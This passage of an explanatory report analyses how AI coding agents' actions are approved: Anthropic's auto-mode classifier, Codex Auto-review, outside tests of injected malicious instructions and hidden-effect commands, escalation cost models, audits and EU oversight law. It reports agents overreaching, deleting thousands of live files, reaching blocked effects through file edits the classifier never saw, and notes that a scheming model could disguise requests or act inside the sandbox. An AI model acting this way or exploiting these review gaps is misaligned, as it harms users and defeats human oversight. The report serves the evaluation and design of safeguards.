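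Anthropic reported in March that it had found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed the problem without doing more harm than good. The current rules require the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch. The approval then covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. The 89% catch rate from the August experiment is weak evidence of how well these rules work, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the difficult cases are those where the user seems to have agreed.

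### Codex's Auto-review

Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands but can't use the network. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. The user normally decides whether to allow an action outside it, but with Auto-review, released in April 2026, a separate Codex agent decides.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions based on OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 (93%) stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer model judges the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex continues in a safer way, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3, so the example implies a 240-fold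 reduction in interruptions. OpenAI's general figure is about 200-fold.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions, though not its hidden reasoning. This gives it more evidence about where a detail came from, but also more text that could mislead it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent receives the reason for a denial and must find a materially safer route or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. After a denial, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

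Both products block an action when the reviewing model does not give a usable verdict. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex blocks the action after a timeout or an unreadable answer. Blocking is safer than the rule in Tanveer's experiment, which counted unreadable reviews as acceptances.

OpenAI tested the reviewer's catch rate on artificial cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in text. The second figure covers only running an outsider's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletion and tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not serious. On a third set of cases, the reviewer caught 96.1% of runs, but a run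 counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even if that action was not the harmful one.

To measure usability, OpenAI checked how many user-approved requests the reviewer also approved. It approved 99.1% of them, so it rarely blocks requests that users would allow. This doesn't show good judgement, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

OpenAI says that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that its testers found cases where the reviewer approved commands it should have stopped. It also says that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. OpenAI recommends other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

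### The effects the companies report

Anthropic reports that customers on its business plans who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests in the morning.

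The design directly reduces interruptions, so there is little reason to doubt those figures. The 25% figure is harder to interpret because the adopters chose auto mode, and people who use agents heavily have the most reason to choose it. They might have produced more pull requests anyway. The count also leaves out the size and usefulness of the changes and the time people spent reviewing them.

At Gusto, a business software company, about 10% of sessions included a denial, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false rejections alone could produce that number. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a session with 26 actions has a 1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10% chance of at least one false rejection. To know how useful the denials are, Gusto would have to check how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

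Anthropic's main evidence on safety in real use comes from a comparison of flagged sessions. It found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The grading model rated the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, each on a scale from 0 to 10. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, and auto mode also did better at every other level Anthropic tested.

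Users tend to approve their riskiest work by hand, which could explain much of the gap. Vorwerck interviewed a Gusto engineer who approves each action himself when a session touches live infrastructure. Those sessions would raise the harm rate for manual approval even if he were an excellent reviewer.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's safety system flags 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions (10 × 6.3%) and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions (30 × 2.4%), so auto mode would have the higher rate. This happens whenever the system flags auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. However, auto-mode sessions probably contain more actions, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode more strongly.

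Using a model as the grader could also bias the results. The grader had to determine whether the user had asked for a harmful action, and the classifier's most common mistake is about the same question. If both models misclassify a vague remark as consent, the classifier allows the action and the grader records that the user requested the harm. This would make auto mode look safer than it is. To detect this bias, people could check a sample of the grades without knowing which mode each session used.

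Anthropic and OpenAI also benefit from these results, because agents that run for hours without stopping are more useful to customers. Anthropic says that auto mode makes its long-running models more practical. Still, both companies published unfavorable figures and warnings, including the 17% miss rate and OpenAI's statement about scheming. The evidence makes it plausible that auto mode is safer than approving actions out of habit, but it can't establish by how much, and it is weaker evidence about how auto mode compares with careful review of high-stakes work.

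### Tests by outsiders

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues ran the first independent test of auto mode (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test.

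Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the deliberately ambiguous requests and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. But even among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. The classifier itself therefore seems to handle vague requests poorly, as its trouble with consent would suggest. Anthropic has since revised the rules several times and now has the classifier check edits to certain protected files.

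In October, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a more basic limitation in *Shall We Approve?*, that the text of a command may not show what the command does. The same `make clean` can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A model then receives a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state.

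The study used 682 tasks where carelessly carrying out a reasonable request causes harm, and 102 where a project's own tool also destroys a protected file. Each of the 102 had a matching safe task with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval system | Harm in 682 general tasks | Harm in 102 hidden-effect tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
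| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, running inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Auto mode made only a modest difference in these tests. However, Wu and colleagues used a Chinese model as the agent and a small OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results reflect auto mode's rules and structure more than the product customers use. The runs without approval also used different agent software. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is fairer because both ran inside Claude Code with the same models.

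In a version of the test outside Claude Code, having a model predict the effects reduced harm about as much as observing them, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when given predictions, compared with 1.0% when given observed effects. Caper added about half a second per allowed command, on top of the model's review. It can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a sent email, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run.

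Anthropic also commissioned an outside comparison of how well the July versions of the two products resist hidden malicious instructions. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with the checks switched off, so the Claude result mostly reflects the models and not auto mode. Auto-review made a larger difference, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

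An incident in September resembles the cases that Wu and colleagues studied. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, a developer asked Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. While clearing out an old test folder, the agent followed links to the live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. The article doesn't identify the permission mode, so the loss can't count as a failure of auto mode. But the incident shows how an instruction to protect the originals can fail when a routine clean-up command deletes more than its text suggests.

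### What users still decide

By late November 2026, new interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode by default on every plan. Exceptions that start in manual mode include sessions in organisations with special settings for US health-privacy law, sessions using older models that don't support auto mode, and automated runs without a chosen mode. Users and administrators can also choose a different default. Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default, which OpenAI recommends for most tasks. Users of the desktop app have to enable Auto-review in order to select it.

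Users of auto mode can set limits in ordinary language. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. But the message may disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Some of its customers also avoid automatic approval when Claude's actions involve other people. The Nuro engineer returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages.

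The user still decides on the plan if they ask for one. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes before it edits the source code. The user can edit the plan, ask for more planning, or approve it and choose whether to check each edit by hand. With the option "Yes, and use auto mode", the user approves the plan and grants permissions in one click. A user who likes the plan may give little thought to those permissions. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the clinic's manager may not hear about time zones unless the plan mentions them.

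The other remaining decision is whether to accept the finished change, but this approval step depends on how the team has set up its project. Anthropic's March rules blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, whereas the current defaults allow it unless the project protects that branch. The current defaults also block the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved.

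Some teams now delegate this decision too. @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese summary of an October post by Anthropic, describes how the Claude Code team reviews its code. Claude writes about 90% of it, and every change goes through automated tests and AI reviews. A classifier then rates each change's risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation and features for internal use, need no human approval, while medium-risk changes need one person and high-risk changes need two. A second classifier can still refer a change to a person when the rating doesn't require it.

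Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic began offering a similar system to customers in November. Teams write a policy specifying which changes Claude may approve. On the Claude Code team, merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team later reversed fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have reversed 20% more changes in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The reversal figures also exclude faults that nobody noticed or that the team fixed another way.

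At this gate, the classifier has to judge quality as well as permission, so auto mode's record with dangerous commands is a poor guide to its performance here. Anthropic warns that the system may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode, which lets a team compare Claude's verdicts with its reviewers' decisions before relying on those verdicts.

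## When a decision should go to the user

A team that lets an automated grader approve some proposals still has to decide which ones a person should review. One way is to compare the time and effort a review would take with the loss it would probably prevent.

### The value of a look

Suppose a grader has just passed a proposal, and *p* is the chance that the proposal is faulty anyway. If nobody else looks, the expected loss is *pL*, where *L* is the loss from letting a fault through. If the user looks, the time costs *c*. The user catches the fault with probability *h*, which leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *h*)*L*. The user may also reject a sound proposal, with probability *f*, and each such mistake costs *K*. (The letters *c* and *f* had other meanings in the formulas for graders.) Asking is worthwhile when

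*c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fK* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*phL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fK*.

Suppose 2% of proposals are faulty (*p*), a missed fault costs $5,000 (*L*), a user review costs $10 (*c*), and the user never rejects sound work. If the user catches half of the faults, a review saves $50 on average, so the loop should ask. If the user catches only 5%, a review saves $5, and the loop should continue without asking. The break-even catch rate is 10%. It rises to about 20% if the user also rejects 5% of sound proposals and each wrong rejection costs $200.

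The catch rate in this formula covers only the faults that the grader missed, which may also be harder for people to catch. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% overall, and at that rate a look would be worth $13.60 in this example. They caught 5% of the commands that the automated check had missed, which would make a look worth about $5.

A better display can change whether a decision should go to the user. With Hossain and colleagues' consequence display, people caught 31 percentage points more of the unsafe actions than with a short description, but they also refused 6 points more of the safe ones. With the same *p* and *L*, catching those extra unsafe actions saves another $31 per look, which outweighs the extra refusals unless a false rejection costs more than about $500.

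### How extra requests lower the catch rate

The formula leaves out approval fatigue because it treats each request separately. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue caused the whole decline and the decline was steady, each prompt lowered the catch rate by about 0.24 percentage points. One extra request followed by 50 others would then reduce the expected savings from those 50 by 50 × 0.0024 × $100 = $12, which is more than the $10 of time the extra request takes.

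A user who is asked less often can therefore catch more faults. For example, an agent might make 100 proposals in a day. Ten change a live database and each have an 11% chance of being faulty, and the other 90 are routine and each have a 1% chance. On average, two of the 100 are faulty. The next table assumes that a user who sees everything catches 5% of the faults and a user who sees only the ten risky proposals catches half.

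| User sees | Faults caught, on average | Loss prevented | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 proposals | 0.1 | $500 | $1,000 |
| The ten risky ones | 0.55 | $2,750 | $100 |

Users may not take more care when they see fewer approval requests. In Yan's study, the group that received fewer requests blocked a smaller share of excessive actions. A team that cuts the number of requests should measure again what share of excessive actions its users block.

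### Estimating the chance of a fault

A team can calculate *p* if it knows how often the AI system makes mistakes and what share of them the grader catches. Suppose 10% of proposals are faulty, and the grader catches 80% of those and rejects no sound ones. Then 2 of every 92 proposals it passes are faulty, so *p* is 2.2%. But this is an average, and the team needs to know which proposals are riskier.

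The grader's own confidence is the easiest guide to obtain, but it is often too high. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had language models predict which of two texts people would prefer. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo was right 72% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 22 percentage points. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number was no better than reading it from the model's internal probabilities.

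Jung and colleagues improved the estimate by simulating disagreement. They showed the model a few examples of one person's preferences, recorded its prediction, repeated this with examples from other people, and averaged the results. With five simulated people, the gap fell from 22 points to about 10. But it also fell to 11 when the examples had random labels, so most of the gain seems to have come from varying the prompt and averaging, not from imitating real people.

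Disagreement between graders is another sign of risk. When Liu and colleagues compared research systems, two AI reviewers independently scored each criterion from 0 to 1, and any criterion on which their scores differed by more than 0.2 was judged again. Agreement is weaker evidence that a decision is safe, because graders often make the same mistakes.

To turn confidence or disagreement into a probability, a team needs proposals that people have judged carefully. It can then group them by the grader's confidence and count the faults in each group. Showing that *p* is very low takes many labels. If reviewers find no faults in *n* proposals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% range). In the $5,000 example, with a user who catches half of the faults, the loop can skip the user only if *p* is below 0.4%. To show that, reviewers would have to check about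 750 proposals and find no faults. A large software company could do this for its routine changes, but the Denver clinic would have to guess *p* from other people's projects.

### Escalation with a guarantee

Under selective evaluation, a grader gives a verdict only when it is confident enough. Jung and colleagues worked out how to choose the confidence threshold so that the verdicts meet a target for agreement with people:

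1. Collect a few hundred comparisons, typically 500, for which people's preferences are known.
2. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the model disagrees with people on the comparisons it is confident enough to judge.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for luck in a small sample.
4. Lower the threshold gradually, and stop before this limit exceeds the chosen risk, α.
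5. For each new comparison, try a cheap model first. If it is not confident, pass the comparison to a stronger one. If the strongest is not confident either, give no verdict.

The guarantee is that

P(model agrees with people | model gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α,

and the procedure fails to deliver this with probability at most δ, which the team also chooses.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ set to 10%. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the models gave verdicts on 56% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of splits. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever it reported at least 90% confidence gave verdicts on 90% of comparisons but met the target in only 42% of splits. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the method gave verdicts on 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of splits. GPT-4-turbo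 was needed for only about a sixth of those verdicts.

The models also tended to withhold verdicts on comparisons where people disagreed more. On average, 82% of people sided with the majority on the comparisons the models left undecided, compared with 90% on the ones the models judged. If a design loop sent the undecided cases to the user, many would be matters of taste, which a user is well placed to decide.

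At the 90% agreement target for summaries, though, the user would receive 44 of every 100 comparisons, and that target may be far too low. If every disagreement were a fault, each check by the user cost $10 and the user caught half of the faults, leaving a 10% disagreement rate unchecked would make sense only for faults that cost up to $200. For a $5,000 fault, the target would have to be 99.6%, and the models would probably withhold almost every verdict.

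The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by labelling the outputs of some chatbots and judging those of others, and the method still met its target in over 90% of splits. A loop that revises a proposal until the grader accepts it violates the assumption more seriously, because it favours proposals that the grader wrongly accepts. The labelled examples should therefore include proposals that have been through the loop. Even then, the guarantee covers only agreement with people, who can make the same mistake as each other.

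*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) places this problem in the literature on triage and "learning to defer". A system that learns to defer considers the person's accuracy as well as its own. It might keep a difficult case that the person would probably get wrong too, whereas a system that uses only its own confidence would hand the case over.

### Learning from the user's overrides

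The research system AutoResearchClaw has a feature called SmartPause that estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses to ask the researcher when the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrides it and runs without pausing at stages the researcher has consistently approved.

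Liu and colleagues did not test SmartPause separately, and their scripted input can't show how it works with people who get tired.

The main risk is that the system learns from careless approvals. A low override rate, like a high approval rate, can mean either that the proposals are good or that users are inattentive. If users never reject sound work, the override rate is *p* × *h*, where *p* is the share of proposals that are faulty and *h* is the share of faulty proposals that users catch. Suppose 10% of proposals are faulty at one stage and a tired user catches a tenth of them. At another stage, 2% are faulty and an alert user catches half. The user overrides 1% of proposals at both stages, so they look equally safe, but nine faulty proposals per hundred get through at the first stage and one at the second.

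Under the cost formula, SmartPause would be right to treat these stages alike, since a user's review saves the same amount at each. Asking a user who catches almost nothing wastes time. But the first stage needs a better grader or a clearer display, and the override rate doesn't show this. Once the system stops asking, it also gets no new overrides, so it can't detect that the user has become more attentive or that the proposals have got worse.

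The threshold, as Liu and colleagues describe it, also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, a stage that the user rarely overrides may be the one that texts every patient. A developer could always pause for approval at stages where a mistake would do serious harm, and continue to ask for approval at random at other stages.

### Random audits

In a random audit, a careful reviewer checks a small share of the proposals the grader approved, regardless of the grader's confidence. This can uncover faults that every grader misses and that the graders' confidence or disagreement would not reveal.

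If an auditor checks 200 approved proposals and finds three faults, the estimate of *p* is 1.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. Auditors also miss faults, so if this auditor catches 60% of planted faults, the estimate rises to 2.5%. The sample has to be random, because an auditor who picks suspicious proposals will find more faults but won't learn how common they are.

Many faults can get past a series of gates, as Liu and colleagues found when they audited 20 finished papers. Some of the papers came from the mode with no human input, and the others from the mode with an approval at all 23 stages. All 20 had the abstract before the title. In 17, the system had turned figure captions into section headings, and in nine, its notes from earlier runs appeared in the text. A reader would notice most of these faults on opening the paper, but the approvals were scripted and did not involve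 anyone reading it.

An audit can happen after the loop has moved on, so nobody has to wait for it. But it may find a fault too late to prevent harm, so it suits work that the team can still correct.

### When a person makes the result worse

A person's review can also make decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

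People and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, as at a user gate.

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. At identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

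A strong AI is hard to improve on. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, and reviewing takes no effort, the cost formula reduces to *ph* > (1 − *p*)*f*: a review helps only when the user catches more errors than they reject correct answers. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time. A user who catches half of its errors must wrongly reject no more than about 1% of its correct answers, or the review does more harm than good. Design loops can usually tolerate a higher rate of false rejections, because each one often leads only to another attempt.

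Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis predate generative AI, but newer studies show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and puts the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, so this estimate rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents did most of the reviewing. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, but even if all 30 were correct, the error rate could still be nearly 10%.

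Human-AI combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways, but it fits the idea of giving the user only the decisions the user makes best.

Giving a person the final decision can improve results. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of making stock decisions, all of which used a conventional planning algorithm. Either a person decided, a language model decided, or a person decided after seeing the model's recommendation. The third scored about 10% higher than the better of the other two.

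### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some decisions should go to the user even if a grader would make fewer mistakes. Many concern taste or purpose, such as the clinic's choice between texting and phoning. No answer is correct until the clinic has chosen, so *p* has no clear meaning. A grader might predict the manager's choice from earlier choices, but the manager may still want to decide.

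Irreversible steps should also go to the user. The formula applies to them in principle, but a team rarely has good figures for an action that its loop takes only once. Pausing for approval also keeps the alternatives open while someone looks for information the grader didn't have.

In some fields, only a qualified person can check the work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), contrasts software, where automated tests can quickly expose many errors, with legal work, which needs a practitioner's assessment. Long-term plans are even harder to check because nobody can look up the best plan for comparison.

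Responsibility is a more complicated reason to send a decision to the user. An approval can record that someone with authority accepted the consequences, and people affected by the decision may reasonably want there to be such a person. But an approval can also shift blame unfairly, as Data & Society warned. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn policymakers about what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, assuming the person's strengths will make up for them.

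### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

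Organisations that use the systems also have a duty, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between providers and users. Awareness of the bias may not help much if the user still has hundreds of outputs to check.

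These articles do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, changed their start dates. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, but it does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

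Article 14 also covers the period when a system is in use, so it does not require developers to add user approval steps to a design loop. A company that uses a coding agent to build a hiring tool would have to design the tool so that people can oversee it, but the article would not require anyone to approve the agent's plan. A service that only sends appointment reminders would probably not count as high-risk.

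### Fewer approvals and a named owner

Some companies want to replace many approvals with clearer accountability. CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond ‘Human in the Loop’* (2026) reports a June interview with Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, who argued that people are too inconsistent to be a dependable check. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he instead proposes "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs show which person it was acting for. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible, even if nobody approved that step.

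The evidence on catch rates supports Brandwine's complaint about repeated approvals. His alternative also gives responsibility to the person who deploys the agent, who can reduce the risk in advance by limiting its access, choosing a better grader or deciding not to use it. A tired reviewer can only accept or refuse the next request. The Next Web reports that IBM has also called for accountability throughout AI development, and has described reliance on humans in the loop as "liability laundering".

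However, holding someone responsible after an outage does not undo it. The prospect of blame may make people careful, but only about dangers they can foresee. The person responsible may also be unable to compensate those who were harmed. Accountability can become as meaningless as a reflexive approval if one employee answers for thousands of actions they cannot practically follow. Reid and colleagues include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that multi-agent systems can produce.

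Amazon introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI assistance after a series of incidents, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company evidently still sees a use for human checks, but Wharton gives no figures on whether the new reviews prevented further incidents.

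The size of the possible loss resolves much of this disagreement. With *p* = 2%, *c* = $10 and no false rejections, a user who catches only 5% of faults is worth asking when a fault would cost more than $10,000. If a fault would cost $1 million, the user's review is worth $1,000 on average. Consequential choices are also rarer than routine ones, so the user should have more attention to give each one. A named owner and random audits are probably enough for cheap, reversible steps, but the owner should decide on expensive or irreversible ones before they are taken.

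A team would still have to define which steps are consequential. An agent that doesn't recognise a danger won't report it, so fixed rules should cover the obvious cases, such as deleting records or contacting the public. At the clinic, such a rule would pause the service before it sent its first real messages. The approval request could state the effect in the manager's own terms, for example that 140 patients will receive a text at 2 a.m. Denver time.
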